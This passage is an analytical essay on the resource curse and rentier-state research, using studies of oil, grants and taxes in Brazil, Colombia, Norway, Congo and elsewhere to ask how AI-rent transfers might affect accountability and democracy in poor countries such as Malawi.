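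The result for democracies is less solid than it looks from the enormous percentage. Judging by his fit statistics, Morrison's separate analysis of democracies includes only about five regime changes in 860 country-years. Including borrowing is also a problem, because lenders may refuse money to a government they expect to fall. Morrison tries to reduce this problem by using the previous year's revenue and controlling for past instability, but lenders also act on what they expect to happen.

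Even if Morrison is right, a stable government is not necessarily accountable. In his theory, lower taxes on the rich make democracy safer, but in Boucoyannis's account of England, they would have removed the nobles' reason to support Parliament. If both are right, AI rents might leave a country with regular elections and a legislature that few powerful people care about.

Under Morrison's theory, losing the money is also dangerous. He worried about Mexico, then a young democracy with declining oil reserves, because its citizens might turn to the elite to replace the lost revenue. If a payer cut off a democracy that depended on AI transfers, the same conflict between citizens and the elite could begin within one budget year.

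### A budget in numbers

A hypothetical country shows how much the route of payment matters. Its residents earn 100 in taxable income and pay 20 percent of it in tax. If they are angry enough, they can withhold half of that tax, which cuts the government's budget from 20 to 10.

Now suppose a foreign payer gives the treasury 40, raising the budget from 20 to 60. Residents can still withhold 10, but that is only 17 percent of the budget, while the payer can withhold 67 percent.

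If the payer gives the 40 to residents instead, and the government taxes it like other income, the budget is 20 percent of 140, or 28. Residents who withhold half of all taxes again cut the budget by 50 percent, while the payer can cut it by 8, or 29 percent. To spend 60, as it could with the treasury transfer, the government would have to raise the tax rate to 43 percent, and collecting that would take far more cooperation from residents.

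The table shows what happens if AI then pushes down what residents earn from work.

| Income from work | Foreign money | Government budget | Budget lost if residents withhold half their taxes | Budget lost if the payer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 20 | 50% | n/a |
| 100 | 40 to the treasury | 60 | 17% | 67% |
| 100 | 40 to residents | 28 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 | None | 4 | 50% | n/a |
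| 20 | 40 to the treasury | 44 | 5% | 91% |
| 20 | 40 to residents | 12 | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 40 to the treasury | 40 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 40 to residents | 8 | 50% | 100% |

When residents have no income from work, they have no financial leverage over a government funded by a transfer to its treasury. If the money goes to residents instead, they can still withhold half of the government's budget. But the payer can now cut off the whole budget, along with the residents' entire income.

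If the 40 came from shares the state owned, residents could still withhold only 17 percent of the budget at full wages. The company could no longer easily stop payments to one country alone, though its home government could.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people can withhold half their taxes. A government might have the payer, or the phone company that delivers the money, deduct the 20 percent tax before residents receive the money. At full wages, residents could then withhold only 10 out of 28, or 36 percent of the budget, and with no wages they could withhold nothing. Workers can also reduce the income that the government taxes by going on strike, but people who live on an AI payment have no work to stop.

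Wages don't have to reach zero for the tax base to shrink badly. In a position paper titled *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of national income:

maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is again capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5 and workers earn 60 percent of national income, the maximum is 46 percent. If workers earn 10 percent, the maximum is less than 10 percent.

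Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI services that governments collect where people use the services. A poor country could raise money from AI this way without hosting any data centers. Residents might end up paying most of the surcharge, as with other taxes on a foreign company's local sales. In that case, the surcharge could preserve the tax bargain better than a transfer would, if residents noticed that they were paying.

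### When a state stops needing its people

Several writers have extended the theory from oil to AI, mostly considering countries that own or host the AI. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a state builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and that schools no longer pay for themselves once AI does the work. They expect the effect to be worse than the resource curse, because an oil state still needs some human workers, soldiers and officials, and knows that its oil may run out.

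Drago and Laine go too far when they treat the financial return as almost the only reason for public spending. Pensioners in rich countries keep their pensions because they vote and because most other people think they deserve the money. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, and cite Norway, but they point out that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil.

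*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond taxes. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people as workers, consumers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in one role after another, they could lose their influence without anyone intending it. The losses could also reinforce each other. For example, a company that no longer needs workers might use its profits to lobby for weaker labor laws, which would make people still easier to ignore.

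Both arguments use oil states as a warning, and some writers exaggerate how badly those states have done. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The more serious complaint there is that citizens have little say in how they are governed.

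Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a catastrophe he considers possible but unlikely. Owners of capital and workers have always needed each other, and he thinks this helped sustain democratic institutions. If AI and robots ended this mutual need, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho also expects the leading AI companies to become powerful enough to launch "the equivalent of national strikes" on countries by denying them access to critical services. He notes that this power depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up, whereas the loss of mutual need does not.

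These arguments become more worrying when the owners are foreign, partly because people in the receiving country cannot vote where the owners live. American AI companies have also never needed many Malawian workers, so there was little mutual dependence to begin with. The companies might value Malawians as customers, but a company does not profit from giving people the money to buy its own products.

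The receiving government may at least have a better reason than the owner's government to look after its people, because the payments could stop. As long as residents can still earn something, it would be prudent to keep them educated and the tax office working as a precaution. Governments often neglect such precautions, and these would be worth very little if human work lost nearly all its value.

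All these theories give too little weight to votes, norms and organization. Voters can remove a government without withholding money from it if officials count the votes honestly and the army accepts the result. Wherever the budget comes from, officials and soldiers may do so because they believe in the rules or fear how others would react if they broke them. The theories are therefore most convincing for countries where elections are already weak, including many of the poor countries where a modest AI payment would be large compared with the budget.

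Oil money did not make the ruler safe even in Iran, the country Mahdavy studied. Oil revenue rose enormously in the 1970s, but clergy, merchants and students organized against the Shah through mosques and bazaars, and his government fell in February 1979. The source of its income still mattered, because oil workers could cut it off. In the last months of 1978 they went on strike and exports almost stopped. A fairly small group of citizens could do this because foreign customers needed oil that Iranians pumped. A government living on transfers from a foreign AI company would have no workers at home who could stop its income by striking.

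## Oil and democracy in cross-country statistics

The Shah fell despite Iran's oil, but one case cannot show whether rulers with oil usually last longer than rulers without it. Since 2001, political scientists have studied this question using data on most of the world's countries. They agree that oil states are on average less democratic than others, but not on whether oil is the reason or when it began to matter.

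### Comparing oil states with other states

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* uses data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross measured oil by fuel exports (including gas and coal) as a percentage of GDP. He measured democracy with the Polity index, which rates countries by how they choose their leaders and how much those leaders' power is limited. He estimated how a country's score depended on its fuel exports five years earlier. He controlled for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

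Ross's scale ran from 0 to 10. On the 0–100 scale that later studies use, an increase in fuel exports equal to 14 percent of GDP lowered the democracy score by 4.9 points over five years. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in the mid-1990s lost about 15 points.

Finding oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so two effects pull in opposite directions. On the 0–100 scale, Ross's estimates imply a change of roughly

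−0.35 × (fuel exports as % of GDP) + 9.2 × ln(new income ÷ old income)

Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 each starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year, or $500 per person. Income rises to $1,300, 38 percent of it from oil. The first term is about −13.5 and the second about +4.5, so the country's score falls by 9 points. If income had started at $8,000, the same exports would have lowered the score by less than 2 points. By this estimate, fairly small sums harm democracy most in poor countries, which are also the countries that a modest AI payment could turn into rentier states.

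Ross found that exports of other minerals were also associated with less democracy, while exports of food and farm goods were, if anything, associated with slightly more. Rentier theory predicts this difference because farming yields little rent and employs many people.

Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, which weakens the comparison. Ten of the fifteen most oil-reliant states in Ross's data were in the Middle East and North Africa. When he allowed for the possibility that the Arabian Peninsula was less democratic for reasons other than oil, the estimated effect of oil fell by 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance alone). His measure of oil is also flawed, because oil's share of GDP rises when a bad government ruins the rest of the economy, even if the country pumps no more oil.

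Ross also reported, in a footnote, that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. Ten years later, the dispute centered on that result.

### Why following each country gives a different answer

Suppose an oil state scores 20 out of 100 on a democracy index in 1970, when its government receives little oil money, and 30 in 2000, when it receives a lot. A neighbor without oil rises from 40 to 65 over the same period. Three reasonable-sounding methods give different answers about how oil money affected democracy.

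| Method | Calculation | Apparent effect of oil |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two countries in 2000 | 30 − 65 | −35 |
| Follow the oil state alone | 30 − 20 | +10 |
| Compare how much each country changed | (30 − 20) − (65 − 40) | −15 |

Comparing the countries only in 2000 attributes to oil a 20-point gap that existed before the money arrived. Tracking only the oil state leaves out how much its neighbor improved. Comparing the changes in both countries avoids these mistakes, but it gives the right answer only if the oil state would have gained as much as its neighbor without the oil money.

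Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought earlier researchers had mistaken long-standing differences between countries for effects of oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they assembled data going back to 1800 and examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, one at a time. In only 8 countries did democracy fall as resource income rose, while in 19 the two rose together and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern.

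Haber and Menaldo also pooled 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 in a model that controls for each country's permanent characteristics and for anything that affected all countries in the same year. They measured oil as the value produced per person, which does not rise merely because the rest of the economy shrinks. An extra $1,000 of oil per person went with an annual change in the democracy score that was 0.055 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100. This association is tiny but statistically significant. They concluded that there was no resource curse and possibly a blessing.

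Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country results are flawed because they follow each oil state alone, without comparing it with countries that lack oil. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014), a reply to their paper, reports that oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil improved much more. Haber and Menaldo's pooled model is harder to dismiss because it compares oil producers with everyone else. Its weakness is that it estimates a single effect of oil across two centuries.

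### What changed in the 1970s

For most of those two centuries there was hardly any oil money to study. In 1918, Mexico became the first country to produce $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the expropriations raised governments' share of oil profits from about half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

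They used Haber and Menaldo's own data to calculate how often countries became democratic before and after this change.

| Annual chance of becoming democratic | Under $100 of oil per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little oil had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic during those 22 years, while one with more than $500 of oil per person had a 15 percent chance. The second figure is based on very few events, since a rate of 0.74 percent a year means about one transition for every 135 years of such governments. Between the two periods, the rate rose in the rest of the world but hardly changed for oil producers as a group.

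Andersen and Ross then let the effect of oil in the pooled model change after 1980. In this version, an increase of about $2,600 of oil per person lowered the score by 1 point over the next five years. When they moved the change to 1984, the loss was 4.7 points. They report smaller long-run losses of 0.6 and 2.9 points, but these look like a mistake. In a model of this kind, the effect of a permanent increase builds up, so the long-run loss should be about two and a half times the five-year loss.

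The estimate depends on the year chosen for the break, and the effect is largest when the break is set at about 1984, a decade after governments had taken over the profits. Andersen and Ross suspect that the money made oil-rich dictators strong enough to resist the wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s, which would explain the delay. They say they cannot prove this without better data on when each country nationalized its oil. By their figures, oil accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

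Oil states may have missed the wave for other reasons. Much of it took place in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where military governments were failing and the Soviet Union stopped propping up its allies. Few countries there produced much oil per person. The model controls for how democratic a country's region is, which accounts for some of this but probably not all. Western governments also protected the Gulf monarchies because they needed the oil. That would be an effect of oil, but it has nothing to do with how the monarchies raised revenue. It would not apply to a country living on AI rents, because the payer would not need anything the country produced.

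### Revenue, taxes and rival dictators

The theory is about the oil money that reaches the government, which the value of oil production measures only indirectly. If two countries each produce $1,000 of oil per person, and one government collects $800 of it while the other collects $200, the theory predicts harm to democracy mainly in the first country. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, tested the effect of revenue directly. They used a new data set that consistently separates ordinary taxes from taxes on oil and minerals, which older sources often mixed together. Haber and Menaldo had collected revenue figures for only 18 countries.

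Prichard and colleagues analyzed the data with several competing statistical methods, including Haber and Menaldo's. Under every method, countries that raised a larger share of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic, and the association was statistically significant in most cases. When the researchers examined tax and non-tax revenue separately, more non-tax revenue was consistently associated with less democracy, but the results for the amount of tax revenue were mixed.

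The evidence that outside money harms democracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that taxation helps it. If outside money is harmful in itself, a government that kept collecting its old taxes alongside an AI transfer might still become less accountable. But causation could also run the other way, from the type of government to its source of revenue. Voters may pay taxes more willingly to a government they elected, and a dictator who expects resistance to taxes may prefer to rely on oil revenue.

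Ross tried to measure how much of oil's effect on democracy passes through taxes. When he added the share of revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent. Adding government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and adding military spending by 6 percent. These tests are rough, but they leave most of the association unexplained. The effect of taxes also disappeared when he allowed two or three years for it to appear, which is hard to reconcile with a tax bargain in which taxpayers gradually win a say in government.

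A dictatorship can also end without becoming a democracy, as in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah with a dictatorship of their own. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007 and counted the two kinds of ending separately. In any given year, about 2 percent of dictatorships gave way to democracy and about 2 percent to another dictatorship. They also split each country's oil income into its long-run average and each year's deviation from that average.

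| | Democracy replaces the dictatorship | Another dictatorship replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Country with more oil income on average | Less likely | No clear difference |
| Year when a country's oil income is above its own average | No clear difference | Less likely |

The link between oil and a lack of democracy appears in comparisons between countries. Within a country, more oil income mainly protects a dictator from other would-be dictators. If oil income rises to about 2.7 times its usual level, a dictatorship's odds of being replaced by a rival one fall by roughly 29 percent. Wright and colleagues also found that dictatorships with rising oil income spend more on their armed forces, and they suggest that this deters coups.

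The estimate for democracy is too imprecise to establish a sharp contrast with coups. The same increase in oil income lowers the odds of democracy by about 4 percent, but the margin of error runs from 34 percent lower to 40 percent higher. Oil could therefore hold back democracy within a country as strongly as it holds back coups, and this study might not detect it. Still, Wright and colleagues found no sign of such an effect even when they looked only at the years after 1979, which weakens Andersen and Ross's argument.

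Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) pools 246 estimates from 29 studies. The overall association between oil and democracy is negative, though it varies with region and institutions. Pooling makes it less likely that the association results from one researcher's choices, but it does not correct problems that the studies share, and most of the studies cover the same countries in the same decades.

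Ross himself now puts the claim more narrowly than he did in 2001: oil makes authoritarian governments more durable.

### Did the institutions come first?

Some democracies have done well out of oil or minerals, which doesn't contradict a claim about how long dictatorships last. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and by the mid-1990s its mineral exports came to 35 percent of GDP, the highest share in Ross's data. It has held regular elections throughout. In 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, the party that had governed for 58 years lost an election and handed over power.

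Many people conclude from such cases that the money's effect depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Some statistics fit this view, including studies cited by Andersen and Ross in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no effect on democracies on average. Morrison, however, expected outside money to make democracies more stable too.

Norway is a poor test because it was already rich, and Ross's estimates imply that oil does little harm in a rich country, whatever its institutions. Botswana is a better test because it was among the poorest countries in the world in 1966, but it is a single country, and people cite it because it turned out well. Venezuela was already a major oil producer when it became a democracy in 1958, and it held competitive elections for four decades. After 1999, an elected president and his successor dismantled the limits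 on their own power. Institutions that existed first seem to improve a country's chances without guaranteeing a good outcome.

The finding that oil does not harm democracies on average is only weak reassurance for a poor democracy that might receive AI money, such as Malawi, because few countries as poor and as politically competitive have suddenly come into oil money. In 2020, Malawi's courts annulled a flawed presidential election, and its voters have removed two sitting presidents since then.

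### From oil wells to AI payments

An AI transfer to a treasury would be the kind of non-tax revenue that Prichard and colleagues tested, so the statistics give some reason to expect it to help dictators stay in power.

These statistics are a poor guide to the size of the effect on democracy. Under the AI 2040 scenario, Malawi would receive $600 per inhabitant, which would slightly more than double the country's income. Ross's formula implies that this would lead to a loss of about 11 points out of 100 over five years, while Andersen and Ross's estimates imply a loss of between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Part of the difference arises because Ross's formula measures the money as a share of the economy, and the other estimates measure it in dollars per person. Malawi would receive far less per person than Kuwait earns, but more as a share of its economy. The share is probably the better guide to what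 a ruler could buy with the money, but the estimate that uses it comes from the comparison between countries, which is the weaker design.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took control of the industry. A government living on AI rents could not take control of the AI industry, because the models, chips and companies would be in another country. It would be more like an oil state of the 1950s, which received the share of profits that foreign companies had agreed to pay. Oil states at that time became democratic about as often as other countries.

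Whether that is reassuring depends on why oil did so little harm then. If the sums were too small, a large AI transfer would still be dangerous. But Andersen and Ross also describe how rulers used national oil companies to hand out favors and hide transactions. If the harm came from that control, a transfer would do less damage, provided the payer published the amounts and the money went into the ordinary budget.

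*Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) describes a growing consensus that oil-rich autocrats often face violent challenges, although they seem to suppress other kinds of pressure easily. Rebels can attack or capture oil fields, which gives the government a reason to pay for a large army. A state living on AI profits earned abroad would have no oil fields to guard, and rebels could not capture its payments by holding a province. Its ruler might still spend the money on soldiers to deal with crowds or disloyal officers.

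The payer might be more useful than the soldiers against disloyal officers. If it promised in advance to cut off any government that came to power in a coup, it could protect the current ruler from rivals better than oil does. The promise would also protect dictators unless it covered only elected governments.

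## Taxes and windfalls compared within one country

Comparisons between whole countries can only partly separate the effect of oil money from everything else that distinguishes Kuwait from Costa Rica. Towns within one country share a constitution, a court system and a national history, which makes the effects of outside money easier to isolate. Researchers have looked for natural experiments, in which an accident of rules or geography gives some towns extra money almost at random. They have also run experiments on citizens to test whether people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes than when it spends money from elsewhere.

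### Brazilian grants that jump with population

Brazil's federal government gives every town a grant that depends on its population bracket. The coefficient in the grant formula rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when a town grows from 10,188 people to 10,189, so one more resident can raise the grant by a third. The coefficient rises again at 13,585, 16,981 and other thresholds. For towns with fewer than 50,000 people, the grant supplies about 40 percent of revenue and local taxes supply only 6 percent. Mayors must spend 30 percent of the grant on schools and health care and can use the rest as they like.

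*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compares towns just above and just below seven of these thresholds, which should be alike in everything except the grant. Some towns received the wrong amount, because of old exemptions and perhaps some manipulation, so the paper compares towns by the grant the formula assigned them and then scales up the differences to allow for the errors.

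The corruption data come from federal audits of towns, which have been picked by public lottery since 2003. Auditors found some irregularity in 79 percent of the 1,202 mayoral terms covered, and severe irregularities such as fraud, favoritism or inflated invoices in 46 percent. The last two rows of the table come from a larger sample of 2,877 elections in which the mayor ran again.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10 percent more grant money |
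|---|---|---|
| Terms with any irregularity | 79% | +4.7 points |
| Terms with severe corruption | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Share of audited money linked to severe corruption | 2.1% | +0.9 points |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Mayors who win re-election | 59% | +4 points |

The auditors mostly examine other federal money, which is earmarked for particular projects, so they found much of the extra corruption outside the grant itself. This suggests that mayors with larger grants were more willing to misuse public money in general.

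Brollo and colleagues explain these results with a model in which voters see the services a mayor provides but not what he steals. If he takes 1 million reais from a budget of 10 million, services fall by a tenth, and voters judge him about a tenth less competent. If the budget is 20 million, the same theft makes him look only a twentieth less competent. Stealing therefore loses a mayor fewer votes in a town with more money. The extra money also makes office more attractive, particularly to people with poor prospects elsewhere, who lose less if the auditors catch them. The incumbent then faces weaker challengers and can steal more without losing office.

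Because the lottery decided when auditors visited, some audit reports came out before an election and others after it. Comparing the two groups shows how heavily voters punish corruption. When a report came out before the vote, an extra 1.84 percent of audited money linked to severe corruption cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 percentage points. In towns due 1.3 million reais more in grants, the penalty was about 17 points. Larger grants made voters (and parties choosing candidates) somewhat more forgiving, but the penalty was still large.

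The evidence on candidates is weaker. Education is a rough measure of quality, and the mayors who won were not detectably less educated in towns with larger grants. Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, repeated the main analysis on a smaller sample. Larger grants again increased severe corruption, but Jiang found no clear effect on challengers' education or on re-election. Real effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample, so these results don't settle whether grants affect either one.

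### Oil royalties and missing money

Residents could gain from a larger budget even if the mayor stole part of it. Caselli and Michaels, in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), looked for such gains in Brazilian towns that receive offshore oil royalties. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays close to 10 percent of the value of its output in royalties. Some of this money goes to coastal towns whose boundaries, if extended to sea, would take in part of an oil field. In the 25 towns with the highest oil output per person, royalties made up about 30 percent of the town's revenue in 2000.

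Caselli and Michaels compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had no oil. The rigs are miles from shore and get their workers and supplies from elsewhere, so the oil had almost no effect on local business. It affected these towns almost entirely through the royalties paid to their local governments. Those royalties resemble an AI treasury transfer more closely than most oil money does, because the transfer would also arrive without a local industry.

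The towns reported spending 18 centavos of each extra real of oil revenue on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport, 10 on health and 5 on payments to households. The census and other records showed little improvement from this spending. Oil areas had, if anything, fewer paved roads and more people living in slums. Garbage collection was better, and an extra million reais was associated with three more teachers and two more classrooms five years later, but neither result held up in comparisons of changes over time instead of levels. Incomes in the poorest fifth of households rose by about 10 centavos for each real per person that the town received.

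Caselli and Michaels call the difference "missing money" and suspect that mayors stole it or used it to buy votes. Their direct evidence is mostly scandals. In Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer in 2000, senior officials were accused in 2008 of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. In a 2004 survey of Campos residents, 66 percent underestimated the city's monthly oil receipts and 15 percent overestimated them.

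Without the two areas that produce the most oil per person, these estimates stay roughly the same but become far less precise.

### Source or size

The Brazilian grants and royalties did some harm, but not necessarily because the money came from outside. In Brollo and colleagues' model, doubling a budget through higher taxes would tempt a mayor just as much as doubling it through grants. If only the size of the budget matters, a government living on AI rents should behave no worse than one that raises the same amount from its own taxpayers. The theory of the rentier state is right only if governments handle money from outside worse than the same amount raised from residents.

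Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, made that comparison, again in Brazil. From 1998, a national development bank lent towns money to improve their tax offices, for example by updating property registers and chasing unpaid bills. Towns chose whether to apply, but then waited between a couple of months and four years for the first loan, depending largely on the bank's backlog. Gadenne compared 339 participating towns with others before and after the loans arrived. Tax revenue rose by 10 to 11 reais per person, or about 10 percent. It did not rise while towns were waiting, so the increase can't be explained just by mayors wanting more revenue.

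To study grants, Gadenne used the same population thresholds as Brollo and colleagues but followed towns as they crossed them. Crossing a threshold brought a town 12 to 14 reais more per person. Towns are as free to choose how they spend this grant as they are with their own taxes.

| Outcome | 10 reais more per person in taxes | 10 reais more per person in grants |
|---|---|---|
| Total town spending | Up by about 10 reais | Up by about 10 reais |
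| Classrooms per 1,000 school-age children | Up by 0.32 to 0.45 (4 to 5 percent) | No detectable change |
| Index of school facilities, such as computers and libraries | Up by about a tenth of a standard deviation | No detectable change |
| Town health clinics | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Corruption found by auditors | No detectable rise | A rise, according to Brollo and colleagues |

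Towns that joined the program were larger and richer than most, and might have spent any extra money better. Gadenne checked this with the small group of towns that both joined the program and crossed a threshold. The grants did not improve schools in those towns either.

Gadenne thinks the difference arises partly because voters know more about the taxes they pay than about grants. Suppose a town's budget rises from 10 to 12 and the mayor takes the extra 2. If the money came from a grant that few residents knew about, most residents see the same services as before and have no reason to complain. If it came from their taxes, they know they paid 2 more and got nothing for it. In towns with a local radio station, where people might hear about the budget, the difference between taxes and grants was not statistically significant. This is only suggestive, since towns with a radio station differ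 from other towns in many ways.

The program also turned more people into taxpayers. Nova Iguaçu, a city near Rio de Janeiro, doubled the number of properties on its register in three years, cut the average property tax rate by nearly half, and still collected much more. Mayors may have built schools because the new taxpayers wanted them. A state that replaced taxes with AI rents would instead have fewer taxpayers.

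However, the program may not have raised taxes at all. Nishida and Sakurai (2025), in *Is it effective or not?*, compared participating towns with 294 that had applied unsuccessfully, a fairer comparison than with towns that never showed interest. They also used a newer statistical method, because the usual one can give wrong results when towns join at different times and early joiners serve as a comparison for later ones. Their three main estimates ranged from a fall of 14 reais per person to a rise of 7, and none was statistically significant. If tax revenue did not rise, something else must explain the better schools in Gadenne's data.

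But Nishida and Sakurai's estimates are too imprecise to rule out Gadenne's. A 10 percent rise would be about 24 reais per person in the prices they use, which is within the margin of error of all three estimates, though only barely for two.

A comparison from Colombia doesn't depend on this program. In *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023), the economist Luis Martínez studied two kinds of revenue that change for reasons mostly outside a mayor's control. A national agency revalues property in different towns in different years, which raises property tax receipts, and the royalties of oil-producing towns change with the world oil price. Extra tax revenue improved local education, health and water services more than extra royalties did. Royalties also made senior local officials more likely to face disciplinary action. Gadenne took an early draft of the paper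 as a sign that the Brazilian result might hold elsewhere.

The result was different in Norway, where some municipalities are rich because hydropower plants provide them with taxes, fees and a share of the electricity. In *Local natural resource curse?* (2015), Lars-Erik Borge, Pernille Parmer and Ragnar Torvik used rainfall and the length of steep river in each municipality to predict its hydropower income, so that they would not confuse the effect of the money with the effect of how well the municipality was run. They then measured how many services, such as schooling and care for the elderly, each municipality produced for the money it had. More revenue made municipalities less efficient, but hydropower revenue reduced efficiency no more than other revenue did.

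A rich municipality can score lower on efficiency without any theft, because it may pay for a swimming pool that the index of services leaves out, or hire a tenth teacher who adds less than the ninth did. Norwegian municipalities also have little control over their main tax. Parliament caps the local income tax rate and nearly all municipalities charge the maximum, so higher tax revenue doesn't mean that residents agreed to pay more. The study therefore doesn't really compare hydropower income with the kind of tax increase that is supposed to start a bargain.

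The source of revenue probably matters more where voters know little about the budget and officials can easily steal from it. Most countries where an AI payment would be large are more like Colombia than Norway in both respects. Norway's experience would be a warning for them even if the source made no difference, because governments seem to become less careful with money when they have more of it, wherever it comes from.

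### What people do when a government taxes them

If governments spend tax money better because taxpayers demand more for it, people should demand more from a government once it starts to tax them. The political scientist Jonathan Weigel tested this in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and described the results in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). In 2016 the provincial government randomly chose some of the city's 356 neighborhoods and sent collectors door to door there to register properties and ask for a property tax. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before.

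In neighborhoods with the campaign, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in those without it. Weigel then counted how many people came to town hall meetings with the government or submitted an evaluation of its work. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points from a base of roughly 16 percent, a 31 percent increase. Participating cost the average person about a day's household income in time and travel, so it took more commitment than answering a survey.

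If the tax affected participation only among those who paid it, it must have led more than four in ten of them to take part. It seems more likely that it also led some people who had not paid to take part. Weigel found that residents of the taxed neighborhoods came to believe that the government had more revenue and a greater responsibility to provide services. The collector's visit may have mattered as much as the payment, because it showed residents that the state existed, had money and knew where they lived.

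Weigel compared being taxed with not being taxed, whereas Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) compared taxes with a windfall. Her experiment involved 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Java that was expecting oil revenue. She led some to think of the district's budget as a windfall and others to think of it as their own taxes. She also told some people in each group, chosen at random, how the district had been spending its money. Among people not given this information, those in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and take political action against the incumbent. But the spending information had a bigger effect on the windfall group, and people who received this information cared about misspent windfalls too.

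Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson found even less difference in Ghana and Uganda. Both countries receive a lot of aid, Ghana exports oil, and Uganda has been preparing to. The researchers randomly varied whether citizens considered public money from taxes, oil or aid, and measured their attitudes and willingness to take small actions. They reported the results in *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda* (2019). In later work they argue that people demand accountability for money they regard as their own, which can include oil and aid.

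### Why a tax might hurt more than a lost windfall

Martin had earlier proposed that taxes might provoke more action because of loss aversion, the finding that people mind losing something about twice as much as they like gaining it. In this account, taxpayers compare what the government provides with the money they had before paying, while people whose government receives a windfall compare it with receiving nothing.

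Suppose one person earns 10 and pays 4 in tax, while another earns 6 and has a government that receives 4 on his behalf from abroad. Both governments provide services worth 2 and waste the rest, so both people end up with 8. The taxpayer feels a loss because he started with 10, while the other feels a gain because he started with 6, even though both governments wasted the same amount.

In a simple version of the theory, the taxpayer acts against the government if

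λ × (T − G) > c

T is the tax, G is the value of the services, c is the cost of acting, and λ is how much more heavily losses weigh than gains. If T is 4, G is 2, c is 3 and λ is 2, the taxpayer acts, because 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 is more than 3. The government would have to provide services worth at least 2.5 to prevent this. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), services worth 1 would be enough.

Martin used games in Uganda to compare the effects of taxes and windfalls. A leader decided how much of a common fund to return to a citizen, who could pay to punish the leader. Citizens who had received the money and then lost part of it to a tax were more willing to punish the leader than those whose fund came from outside.

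The experiment in *Accountability and taxation* separated two differences between a tax and a windfall. Taxpayers have worked for the money, and they have already possessed it. Participants demanded more accountability when both were true. If loss aversion alone explained the demand, having possessed the money would be enough.

This complicates plans to send AI money directly to people and let their government tax it. People would hold the money before it was taxed, but they would not have worked for it. If a phone company deducted the tax before passing the payment on, they would never have held the taxed portion either. The government would still formally depend on residents for revenue, but such a tax might not make residents care much about how the government spent it.

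### Reconciling the results

The surveys in Ghana and Uganda measured opinions and the Kananga study measured action, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Telling an interviewer that the government should account for its oil money takes little effort, whereas people in Kananga gave up about a day's income. Some people probably hold the same opinions about windfalls and taxes but act on them only when a tax collector comes to the door.

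Respondents to a survey about oil money learn from it that the money exists. Outside an experiment, nobody tells most people this, as the guesses in Campos dos Goytacazes show. The survey may therefore remove the difference between taxes and windfalls that matters most in ordinary life. That would also fit Paler's result, in which information about spending made people care about windfalls, and Gadenne's result for towns with a radio station.

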